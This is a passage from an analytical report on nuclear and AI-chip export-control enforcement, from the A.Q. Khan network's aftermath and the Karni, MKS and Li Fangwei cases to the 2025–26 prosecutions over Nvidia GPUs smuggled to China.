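Foreign governments had left the prosecutors short of evidence. *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), a diplomatic cable from U.S. Consulate Frankfurt, reports a prosecutor's statement that of fifteen requests for help, only those to Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia received a proper response. The United States and Britain had answered partly or not at all. South Africa's refusal did the most damage, because much of the evidence was probably there. Yet South African prosecutors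 thanked the American and British governments for their help against Wisser, so both were willing to support some trials.

Khan himself stayed in Pakistan, out of foreign investigators' reach. In 2008 he withdrew his confession and said his government had known everything.

The Swiss government did more than any other to obstruct a trial. In 2007 it refused to let prosecutors pursue the Tinners' work for the CIA, which was an offence under Swiss law. That November it ordered the destruction of the seized material, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. American and Swiss officials had a serious argument for this, since the files held nuclear information that could help terrorists. Frantz and Collins wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2011) that the CIA also wanted to hide its payments to the Tinners and protect six officers whom Switzerland planned to prosecute. The loss of most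 of the accounting records weakens the official argument, because bank statements contain no instructions for building a bomb.

Prosecutors were able to rebuild a case from copies that survived in other archives, but taking it to a full trial was risky. The judges complained that the agreed sentences were only a fifth of the maximum, but accepted them because a trial might have collapsed and left the Tinners without any conviction. They gave little weight to the family's work for the CIA, which they thought the Tinners had done mainly for money and from fear of prosecution.

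The verdict is probably not the strong deterrent that Albright and Rietz consider it to be. The judges presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, and they suspected that some was still hidden. A trader weighing those sums against a sentence nine years later, with good odds of never facing trial, might well take the risk. German courts had been firmer in an ordinary case. In 1998 Ernst Piffl, whose firm had sent unfinished centrifuge parts to Pakistan, received a sentence of three and a half years, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. The authorities had confiscated his last consignment in Germany, so they already had the main evidence.

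### Resolution 1540 and the new national laws

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state, including those outside the NPT. States must not help non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for such actors to manufacture, acquire or traffic in these weapons, or to finance an attempt. They must also secure sensitive materials and control their export, transit, transshipment and re-export, with checks on end users and penalties for violations. The controls must extend to brokering and to services such as finance and transport.

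These duties cover most of what Tahir did in Dubai. But the resolution lets each state decide which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and sets no minimum penalty. A committee collects national reports and arranges assistance, but it cannot punish a state that does nothing. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without the lawful authority of any state. If Khan had been following government orders, as he later claimed, the bans on non-state actors would not have applied to him, although Pakistan would still have had a duty to control exports.

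In 2007 the United Arab Emirates passed a law requiring a licence to export or re-export strategic goods, including dual-use items. American pressure probably mattered as much as the resolution, since earlier that year the Commerce Department had proposed tighter licensing for countries through which goods were often diverted. The Emirates replaced the law with a stricter one in 2021.

Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. The Act covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering, and includes a catch-all control. Malaysia's control list now follows the nuclear lists, so SCOPE would have needed a permit for its casings whether or not it knew what they were for. This closes the gap the police relied on when they cleared the company, but it would not stop a supplier who described the casings as ordinary pipe.

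Much less is public about enforcement. In 2009 the Emirates seized North Korean weapons bound for Iran from a ship in one of its ports, and in 2010 it announced that it had closed about 40 companies for breaking UN sanctions on Iran. Both actions show a willingness to intervene that was missing in Khan's time, but they concerned UN sanctions and are weak evidence of how it handles routine licensing. Few prosecutions under either country's export law have become public. Malaysia did extend the use of its Act to American AI chips in 2025.

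In the German and Swiss cases, prosecutors struggled less with gaps in the law than with intelligence agencies that did not release their files and other governments that did not answer requests for evidence. A better statute gives prosecutors an offence to charge, but it does not compel either kind of cooperation.

### A ring or a star

How much the weak punishments matter depends partly on whether the remaining suppliers could do business without Khan. Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba, in *Proliferation Rings* (2004), feared that developing states could increasingly supply one another. North Korea had missiles to sell, for instance, and Pakistan had centrifuge technology. As such states learned to make more of their own equipment, they would need less from Western companies, and export controls would lose much of their effect.

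Alexander Montgomery replied in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) that the trade looked more like a star, in which customers dealt with a central supplier and hardly at all with each other. He also argued that much of the skill in building centrifuges is tacit, so engineers must learn it by practice and not just from drawings. A customer would therefore find it hard to become a seller, and removing the central supplier would break the network.

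Nobody is publicly known to have offered a whole centrifuge plant for sale since 2004, which fits Montgomery's account. Libya's failure to get a cascade working, even with complete drawings, supports his point about skill.

His model of the network as a star needs some correction, because Tahir was a second centre, and arresting Khan alone might have left Tahir in business. German prosecutors disagreed about whether Lerch belonged to the network. One said in 2006 that Khan had relied on a "circle of proven helpers" that included Lerch, according to Dawn. Two years later another said that Lerch had helped Libya without being a member, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008). Suppliers with several customers could also survive the loss of any one of them. South Africa warned in September 2007 that parts of the network might still be active, according to the Mail & Guardian.

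Khan's removal also came too late to stop Iran and North Korea, which both went on to build centrifuge plants.

The best evidence for Braun and Chyba's argument comes from Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor, and the United States said North Korea had helped to build it. This was one state supplying another without Khan, but it was a sale by a single supplier to a single customer. No exchange among several states has come to light on the scale that Braun and Chyba feared. Khan's former customers have not become independent of foreign industry either. Iran went on buying dual-use goods abroad, so export controls could still block some of its purchases.

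## Three later nuclear and missile procurement cases

Pakistan had other channels for foreign equipment besides A.Q. Khan's network. In the summer of 2003, while the Malaysian factory was sending its last casings to Dubai, an unrelated Islamabad businessman, Humayun Khan, was ordering American electronics through a dealer in Cape Town. How far enforcement got in his case depended on a manufacturer's help. In two later cases, both involving Iran, it depended on dishonest sales staff and the government of China.

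### Asher Karni and the spark gaps

The dealer, Asher Karni, was an Israeli who had worked for years at a company that bought sensitive electronics for the South African military. By 2003 he was running his own firm, Top-Cape Technology, from home. Humayun Khan first asked him for oscilloscopes, which record fast electrical signals and are useful in testing nuclear weapons. Khan was an authorised distributor for the maker, Tektronix, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005), so he knew the instruments needed an American licence. He warned Karni not to reveal their destination. Karni sent three to Pakistan that year. A New York firm had sold Karni one but balked at an order for 36 more after he told it to keep quiet about the end user, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale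 of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks*.

In June 2003 Khan asked for triggered spark gaps, which are fast high-voltage switches. Hospitals use them in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also trigger a nuclear weapon. Karni approached the manufacturer's French sales agent, who told him he would need an American licence and would have to certify that the switches would stay in South Africa and not be used in nuclear work. Karni turned Khan down. Khan pressed him by e-mail to try another source, and nine hours later Karni agreed, according to Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005).

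Karni then went through a broker in New Jersey, whose president later said the firm had been cleared. The United States allowed exports of spark gaps to South Africa but required a licence to send them to Pakistan, and South Africa had no law against re-exporting them. Karni therefore needed a believable South African user. Around 1 August the broker ordered 200 spark gaps from PerkinElmer Optoelectronics in Massachusetts and named a South African hospital as the end user, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*.

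The hospital story was weak. PerkinElmer confirmed that a hospital normally orders five or six switches. The hospital, Baragwanath in Soweto, did not buy its first lithotripter until November 2004, and a urologist there told PBS's *Underground Market* that it had no use for 200 switches. Karni's lawyer gave an innocent explanation in FRONTLINE/World's *The Double Life of Asher Karni* (2005), saying that Karni had hidden the real customer so that the supplier could not cut him out. Middlemen do have that reason for secrecy, so a seller may not find it suspicious. But when the lawyer heard about the French agent's warning, he conceded that Karni might have suspected he needed a licence.

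An anonymous informant in South Africa had told the Commerce Department about the plan in July, before the broker placed the order. An agent on the case told PBS that the informant's tips were accurate and came almost daily. The tips make it impossible to know whether PerkinElmer would have questioned the order on its own. Seema Gahlaut, an export-control researcher, told Mother Jones there was a fifty-fifty chance that the deals would never have come to light without the tip.

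The agents asked PerkinElmer for help, and the company agreed to disable the switches before shipping them. This was a controlled delivery, in which investigators let a suspect shipment go ahead under observation to see who receives it. The first 66 switches left the factory at the end of September, travelled from New Jersey to Cape Town in early October, and reached Islamabad through Dubai on 21 October.

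In the Libya case, the CIA had to choose between seizing goods early and letting working goods through. The investigators pursuing Karni largely avoided that choice because PerkinElmer had disabled the goods he ordered from it. Seizing the boxes in New Jersey would have given them evidence only of a false end user on an export to a permitted country. By waiting, they recorded the unlicensed shipment to Pakistan and identified the recipient, who got nothing he could use. But the method worked only for the disabled goods. In August, a month after the first tip, Karni diverted two oscilloscopes to Pakistan, and the official accounts do not mention any attempt to stop them.

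On 11 December, American agents searched the broker's offices while South African police searched Karni's, although, according to Mother Jones, he had broken no South African law. The police left him free and let him keep his passport. Three weeks later he flew to Colorado for a skiing holiday, and agents arrested him at Denver airport. He pleaded guilty to five felonies. In August 2005 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, far below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the investigators. He had stood to make about $80,000 on the spark gaps.

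A grand jury indicted Humayun Khan in April 2005, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005). He told PBS he was a scapegoat. Kerr reports in *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* that a Pakistani diplomat denied Khan had bought anything for the nuclear programme. Khan remained in Pakistan, so no American court could test the charges. Anonymous officials had complained to the Los Angeles Times that the State Department would not let agents go there to question him, for fear of offending an ally.

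The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* barred both men from dealing in American goods until August 2015. The ban was probably a small obstacle for Khan, who was accused of buying through a middleman in another country. PerkinElmer's help had required little from the company, but without it the agents could not safely have let the switches reach Islamabad.

### The MKS pressure transducers

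A controlled delivery works because the manufacturer cooperates with the investigators. In the next case, some of the manufacturer's staff were working for the buyers.

MKS Instruments of Andover, Massachusetts, makes pressure transducers, which are electronic gauges that both chip factories and enrichment plants need. Exporters need an American licence to send them to China and may not send them to Iran at all.

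In May 2012 agents arrested Qiang Hu, the sales manager of MKS's Shanghai office, at a hotel near the company's headquarters. The complaint covered seven types of transducer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors alleged that since 2007 he and others had sent thousands of transducers to unauthorised users in China, using licences that the government had issued to other MKS customers or that they had obtained in the name of a front company, according to Security Magazine's *U.S. Charges Chinese National with Illegal Nuclear Related Exports*. Hu later pleaded guilty to using false end-user information to deliver transducers worth more than $6.5 million, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*.

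Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012) pointed out that the goods left the United States under real licences. Customs officers therefore had no discrepancy to find. The two methods also defeated different checks. A licensing officer investigating a front company might have noticed that it had no factory. If the licence named a genuine customer, the officer would have found a real business with a real need for pressure gauges, and could have discovered the fraud only by going back after delivery to count them.

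Karni's false end user came to PerkinElmer from outside the company, and somebody there could compare the order with what hospitals usually buy. In Shanghai, the employee who should have noticed a false customer was supplying the false information. American licensing officers and a company's head office both rely on the company's local staff to know who the customers are. The later allegations against insiders at the server maker Super Micro involve the same weakness.

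Hu's plea concerned customers in China. The prosecution of Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, revealed the sales to Iran. According to the Wisconsin Project, MKS employees created shell companies to pose as end users in both cases, but this does not show that Hu supplied Cheng.

Cheng had been doing business since 2005 with Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, an Iranian importer who also worked for a company called Eyvaz, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2014). He first sold Jamili thousands of Chinese-made parts with nuclear uses. From February 2009, the two men and others in China also sought MKS transducers. Cheng later admitted to causing the export of 185 of them in 2009. The transducers went to China under fraudulently obtained licences, and Cheng removed their serial numbers in Shanghai's free-trade zone before they went on to Iran, according to the department.

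Removing the serial numbers made the fraud harder to trace. Photographs of an Iranian centrifuge plant show transducers that an expert could identify as made by MKS, but without serial numbers the company could not easily look up which customer had supposedly bought each one. A study by the proliferation researcher Leonard Spector, which NTI describes, traces the route of such transducers from Massachusetts to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

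Official accounts differ on the total. The U.S. Department of Justice says Cheng supplied 1,185 transducers from 2009 to 2011, which would mean 1,000 came in the two years after the shipments he admitted. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods* gives nearly 2,000. The prosecutors' figure is more precise, but even that is a large number to get past a system that required a licence for every export.

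British authorities arrested Cheng in February 2014 and extradited him that December. He pleaded guilty to six counts. In January 2016 a judge in Boston sentenced him to nine years, which ICE called the longest American sentence for export violations up to then. The judge found that Cheng had knowingly given material support to the development of a nuclear weapon, which Iran has always denied seeking. Prosecutors had presented evidence that Iran was secretly building its underground enrichment plant at Fordow when the first four shipments arrived.

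Ten days before Jamili's Chinese supplier was sentenced to prison, the United States dropped its charges against Jamili as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran, according to Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016). Prosecutors gave up little in practice because they did not have him in custody, but the exchange put the man accused of buying for Iran beyond prosecution. GW Thompson Law's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* observes that this raises questions about the message to other middlemen.

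MKS was not a target of the investigation and cooperated with it, but it was helping to reconstruct sales that its own employees had already falsified. PerkinElmer had been able to help before the goods left because an outsider had warned the agents in time. A manufacturer that is willing to obey the law can still supply an enrichment plant for years if the employees who vouch for its customers are lying.

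### Li Fangwei

Karni, Hu and Cheng all pleaded guilty, and each was arrested outside the country where he did business. Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also known as Karl Lee, has never given American agents the chance to arrest him abroad. Prosecutors called him a "principal contributor" to Iran's ballistic missile programme, according to The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014). He has not stood trial in the United States, so the accusations remain unproven.

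In 2006 the US government barred him from doing business with American companies. In 2009 the Manhattan district attorney charged him and his company, LIMMT, with falsifying business records to get payments through New York banks. Federal charges, including money laundering and wire fraud, followed in April 2014, according to the Associated Press (2014).

The charges are financial because Li allegedly used Chinese companies to sell Iran "metallurgical goods" and other items, so there was often no American product or exporter to regulate. But international buyers often pay in dollars, and those payments usually pass through banks in the United States, which would have refused a payment that carried a sanctioned name. Prosecutors alleged that Li avoided this by using a large network of front companies to move millions of dollars through American institutions, according to Iran Watch's *Reward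 for Information on Li Fangwei* (2014). The sanctions made such payments an offence with which prosecutors could charge him.

If the indictment is right, they had not put him out of business. In 2014, eight years after the first ban, the Treasury Department added eight more of his alleged front companies to its sanctions list. Investigators could evidently identify his companies, but he could replace them. He probably lost some time and some customers with each new name. Nobody has published figures showing whether Iran received fewer missile parts as a result.

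Seizing his money did more direct damage. The funds were in overseas banks, where American officials could not seize them directly, but foreign banks keep correspondent accounts at American banks to make payments in dollars. The U.S. Department of Justice explained that if investigators have probable cause to believe a foreign bank holds money subject to forfeiture, American law lets them take funds from that bank's correspondent account instead. The foreign bank then has to recover the loss from its customer or bear it. The government seized nearly $7 million this way, and the U.S. Marshals Service held the money until a court could decide on its forfeiture. The method gives foreign banks a reason to examine such customers more carefully, but it works only on money that prosecutors can trace to a bank with an account in the United States.

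The State Department also offered up to $5 million for information leading to Li's arrest or conviction, which The Diplomat called unprecedented for a supplier of this kind. A reward is most useful when the police do not know where a suspect is, but American officials already knew that Li lived in China. The money might have tempted an associate to hand over documents or report a trip abroad, but it could not make Chinese police arrest him. Export Law Blog's *U.S. Long Arm Stretches But Likely Won’t Reach Its Chinese Target* (2014) expressed doubt from the start that the United States would get him.

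China has no extradition treaty with the United States and did not have to enforce American sanctions. UN resolutions did oblige it to restrict missile-related sales to Iran, however, and Chinese authorities could have investigated Li under Chinese law. Other countries had helped in similar cases. South African police had searched Karni's office even though they had no local offence to charge him with, and Britain had extradited a Chinese citizen for breaking American export law. American officials could seize some of Li's dollars and make his companies harder to use, but they needed China to search his premises, stop his shipments at the port or arrest him. China never handed him over.

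## American shell companies that bought Nvidia chips for China

The buyers in Operation Gatekeeper, the chip-smuggling investigation that the Justice Department made public in December 2025, bought Nvidia chips from sellers inside the United States and then sent them abroad without applying for export licences. Sihai Cheng's pressure transducers, by contrast, left the country under fraudulently obtained licences.

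American export law covers shipments out of the country and later transfers between foreign countries or users. A sale by a company in North Carolina to one in Texas is neither, so the seller needs no export licence, however powerful the chips are. If the buyer ships them abroad, it becomes the exporter and has to apply for any licence required. The buyer or its freight agent must also file an export declaration if the goods are worth $2,500 or more or need a licence. Officials normally learn of the goods only from that declaration, so until it is filed the only check is whatever the seller asks about the end user.

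A seller has some legal reason to ask where a customer will send the goods. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement in the Gatekeeper case, cites a smuggling statute that also applies to anyone who sells goods knowing that they are meant for illegal export. But a seller who believes a customer's lies does not have that knowledge.

### Hao Global's orders

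Alan Hao Hsu owned Hao Global LLC, which Click2Houston (2025) describes as a shell company in Sugar Land, near Houston. He and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said Hsu's conviction was the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025).

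Hsu's supplier was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, according to The Wire China, which drew on his plea agreement. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, so the order contained up to 480 chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a logistics company collected the goods in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Some of Hsu's purchases also reached China through Malaysia, according to O'Neill.

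Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. The Justice Department traced more than $50 million in wire transfers to China. On 15 January 2025, for example, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hao Global's bank could have matched the two payments, but Lenovo saw only the second.

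The Wire China linked Fortune Global to Shengda Global Service Technology, a Shenzhen logistics company, using an internet registration and a supplier's regulatory filings. O'Neill also describes the Hong Kong buyer as affiliated with a Shenzhen company, but names neither company.

For the second order, Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand, where such chips could be exported without a licence. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions. The first 32 baseboards reached Atlanta in February 2025, where agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) detained them. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

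The smugglers may have made a mistake by falsely describing the goods. A true description would have shown officials that the boxes held advanced chips, but the papers would still have been in order if the declared customer was in Thailand. Because the exporter also misdescribed the goods, agents could find a discrepancy by opening a box.

The chips that reached China through Hsu were probably worth much less than the $160 million total. That figure covers more than 7,000 GPUs that he initially agreed to buy, including chips that agents stopped and probably some that he never received. The Wire China describes two orders totaling 2,880 GPUs and $66.4 million, and O'Neill puts Hsu's purchases at $60 million or more.

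Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that such quantities were too small for the clusters of 100,000 or more chips needed to develop the most advanced models, but could still serve research institutes or military users. Nvidia replied that the Chinese military had enough domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones. Even a cluster of 7,000 H100s or H200s could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about six weeks.

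### Relabelling in New Jersey

After the Atlanta detention, Hsu began to use warehouses around New York that handled freight for Chinese customers. On 14 March 2025 Hao Global arranged to collect more GPUs from its supplier's distribution centre, and they reached a New York warehouse the next day, according to O'Neill. BIS had stopped Hsu's previous shipment about a month earlier, but it is not clear whether Lenovo knew this. Agents may have let the new shipment go ahead to see where it went, although O'Neill does not mention any surveillance of the warehouses before May.

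Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, ran a small company that provided computer services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. Prosecutors charged him in December 2025 with conspiracy to smuggle goods. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired men to cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand, and that the warehouse operator knew the men as "engineers" who had supposedly come to test the equipment.

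On 29 April 2025 a member of the group's chat reported that the men had finished all 60 units for that day. The units were apparently baseboards, and 60 of them would have been worth about $11 million at the price Hsu had paid. One of the workers, whom Gong allegedly paid in cash or by cheque, told agents that Gong never explained what the labels were for. The worker suspected that "it was not a good thing" because he had seen videos about the export restrictions.

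From 12 March a New York shipping company filed export declarations for "adapters" bound for an air freight facility near Toronto. It stated that no licence was necessary, left the classification field blank, and named a Colorado company as the exporter. At that company's address, agents found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and they could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity. The contact person was an employee of the Shenzhen technology company. The Wire China reports that the goods probably went on from Canada to China.

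The bill of lading for one shipment in March directly named the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of three pallets of "adapter groups". O'Neill believes that these were Nvidia GPUs because the description matched the false labels, but he does not report that anyone inspected them. If he is right, the smugglers did not need a false buyer for this shipment, because they had described the goods as something not subject to export controls.

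The declarations were in the government's database for two months. An officer who looked at a single declaration would have seen a box of adapters listed as going to Canada. O'Neill's account of the pattern is based on one shipping company's records, which agents searched after they had found the warehouse.

### The missing pallets

On 10 May 2025 a representative of the logistics company that leased the New Jersey warehouse told agents that the warehouse held 14 pallets and that 26 more were on the way. Two days later an undercover agent visited and spoke Mandarin with one of the men changing the labels, who said the new labels were for "export purposes". On 13 May BIS detained the goods, which were worth more than $30 million.

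Not all the chips had come from Hsu, and Hao Global was evidently only one of the network's suppliers. Two bills of lading listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, and an invoice showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s for delivery to Australia. O'Neill also dates the Hong Kong company's part in the conspiracy to November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first order.

The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen the GPUs. On 20 May somebody connected with Fortune Global offered him $1 million for their return, but wanted a team to inspect them first, according to The Wire China. The Justice Department alleges in a complaint against Benlin Yuan that he then helped to organise six inspectors, at least four of them his employees, and agreed that they should not say the goods were going to China. Yuan, a Canadian citizen, headed Asiacom Americas, a Virginia company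 that installs and manages data centres for customers and has a parent company in Beijing.

The inspection took place on 27 May at a government-controlled warehouse, while investigators watched on surveillance cameras. The inspectors were satisfied, and an associate wired the $1 million to a government account. When three lorries came for the pallets the next day, agents detained the goods again.

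Agents investigating Asher Karni, a South African dealer in spark gaps, identified the recipient by letting a disabled shipment go to Pakistan. The Gatekeeper agents achieved something similar without letting the chips leave the country, by seizing them and waiting to see who wanted them back. If they had seized the pallets and done nothing more, they would have identified the warehouse workers but probably not the people who were ready to pay for the chips.

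Yuan allegedly also discussed giving BIS a false account of the customer to get the goods released. Prosecutors date his part in the conspiracy from about 21 May, when the government already held the New Jersey chips. An allegation about a separate batch of GPUs may therefore be important at his trial. According to the complaint, his company stored that batch for the Hong Kong logistics company and eventually shipped it out of the United States. An employee cooperating with investigators said Yuan had objected to putting false labels on these GPUs because the labels might look suspicious.

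### Pleas and an order on evidence

Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violation, and has agreed to cooperate with the authorities, according to Covering Katy News. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but no sentence has been widely reported. Judges often delay sentencing until a defendant has finished cooperating. Hao Global could be fined up to twice the gain from the offence, but a fine has little effect on a shell company unless investigators can find its money.

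Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Gong faces up to ten years and Yuan up to twenty.

The government's new policy of allowing H200 sales to China complicated the prosecution because many of the smuggled chips were H200s. In early June 2026 a federal judge in Houston, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors in a chip-smuggling case, apparently Gong and Yuan's, to give the defence unpublished White House material on the policy. The Justice Department argued that the communications were privileged. Hoyt had indicated that failing to produce them would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

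On 15 June the judge withdrew his demand for White House records and postponed the trial. He reasoned that the department had already met its duty to disclose evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The demand and its withdrawal both concerned what prosecutors had to hand over, and neither excluded evidence from the trial.

The White House papers might have helped the defence argue that the exports did little harm, but they are unlikely to have shown that the exports were legal. An exporter still needs a licence to send an H200 to China, and according to the Justice Department's complaint, neither Yuan nor the companies he allegedly worked with had one or had an application pending. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that prosecutors have to enforce the law as it stood when the exports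 happened, even if the White House later relaxes it.

### Three other prosecutions

American prosecutors have made similar allegations against the owners or associates of three other companies. In August 2025 they accused two Chinese nationals of exporting GPUs through ALX Solutions in California, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). In November they charged four people over shipments through Janford Realtor, a Florida front company, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California. The details below are allegations.

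| | ALX Solutions | Janford Realtor | Earthmade Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2022 to July 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | 2023 to 2024 |
| Goods | GPUs for AI, maker unnamed | Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs, ten HP supercomputers | Servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs |
| Value | At least 20 shipments; one payment of $1 million | $2 million paid to one supplier | More than $300 million |
| Route | Singapore and Malaysia | Malaysia and Thailand | Malaysia and Singapore |
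| Cover | Freight companies as recipients; a false label | Front company; false contracts and shipping papers | False documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore |
| How detected: evidence made public | Export records compared with payments | Wire transfers from China | Bank records, e-mails and a packing list |
| Last reported status | Two arrests, August 2025 | Four people charged, one arrest, November 2025 | Indicted 29 September 2026, arrested 1 October |
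| Main sources | Justice Department, Export Compliance Daily | Maruccia, CyberScoop | Justice Department |

Prosecutors have described their evidence in these cases, but not always what first made investigators suspicious. In the ALX case, the evidence is that the company declared exports to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but was never paid by them. Its payments came from Hong Kong and China, including the $1 million in January 2024. A customs officer sees who receives the goods and a bank sees who pays, so neither would notice the mismatch without the other's records.

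The Janford figures are less certain. Maruccia writes that at least 50 H200s reached China, but smuggling charges can also cover failed exports, so this claim may be too definite. The company's name suggests it was a property business, which should have led any honest seller of AI chips to ask questions.

Lui's case involves much more money. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies do not normally need AI servers, so the payments would have looked suspicious to anyone who saw them, but Earthmade's suppliers had no reason to see them.

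The indictment describes one order for 27 H100 servers costing about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A packing list showed that they went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners e-mailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The sender may have seen no risk in putting this in writing to a Malaysian official, because Malaysia did not apply its Strategic Trade Act to American AI chips until 2025.

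At the price in that order, $300 million would buy more than a thousand servers. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* refers only to buyers in China. It also reports that prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail because he might flee.

By November 2026 the government had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The six appear to be the Gatekeeper, ALX, Janford, Earthmade and Super Micro cases and one over servers ordered for supposed customers in Thailand, because their defendants total 17. The first four cases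 account for ten people and one company, Hao Global, and the other two for three people each. One of the Super Micro defendants pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Super Micro Contractor Pleads Guilty In $2.5 Billion AI Chip Diversion Case*.

### What the sellers asked

Lenovo obtained a name or location for the end user of each of Hsu's orders, but both were false. It told The Wire China that it had made a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, that its compliance programme was rigorous and that it had cooperated fully with the authorities. Lenovo's description of the sale fits the first order, but for the second Hsu had named a customer in Thailand, so Lenovo had reason to know that the chips were going abroad.

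Several facts about Hao Global should have prompted further questions. It was a shell company with no evident use for thousands of GPUs. It bought bare baseboards, which have to be built into servers, while most users of AI chips buy complete servers. Its supposed end user also changed from an American one to a Thai one within about three months. These facts don't prove smuggling, since resellers often serve several customers. But a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the first order needed a site with roughly 600 kilowatts of power, not counting cooling. Lenovo could have asked for the site's address and spoken to whoever ran it.

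Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that Nvidia might not be to blame if its own checks were perfect but a server builder did none. He asked whether Lenovo should have done better. Nvidia sells mostly to large partners, who sell to others, so it may know a partner well without knowing the partner's customers. Its spokesman John Rizzo claimed that the company's "rigorous" controls extended even to sales of older chips on secondary markets, according to Maruccia. That claim is hard to reconcile with Hsu's purchases. Nvidia refuses to support or repair restricted products, which makes smuggled chips less valuable but does not keep them from leaving the country.

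Sellers asked more questions about the supposed Thai customers. When a defendant named English ordered servers in October 2023, the seller warned that American companies could not sell to businesses or end users with headquarters in China, according to the Justice Department. In February 2024, the Californian maker of the chips for 600 of these servers tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through.

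This is the clearest example in these cases of a seller's check that worked. The chipmaker looked for the customer instead of relying on a signature. But in April 2024 English allegedly went back to the same seller for another 500 servers on behalf of a different Thai company, and signed a certificate naming that company as the end user. The first refusal had delayed him by some months and left him unable to use one company name. The certificate could help prosecutors because it contains a statement they can prove false, but it gave the seller no independent evidence that the customer would use the servers.

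Questioning the buyer does not help if the seller is part of the scheme. Prosecutors allege that Brian Raymond, an Alabama supplier whose company received the $2 million, was such a seller. He is one of the four Janford defendants. If the allegation is true, the case resembles that of MKS Instruments, where sales staff who should have checked the customers helped to invent fake ones.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the Commerce Department has since said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Where such a rule applies, an exporter who names a foreign end user will have to convince a government official as well as the seller. The rule would not have covered Hsu's first order as he described it to Lenovo, because he said the chips were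 staying in the United States.

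## Servers diverted through Southeast Asia and Taiwan

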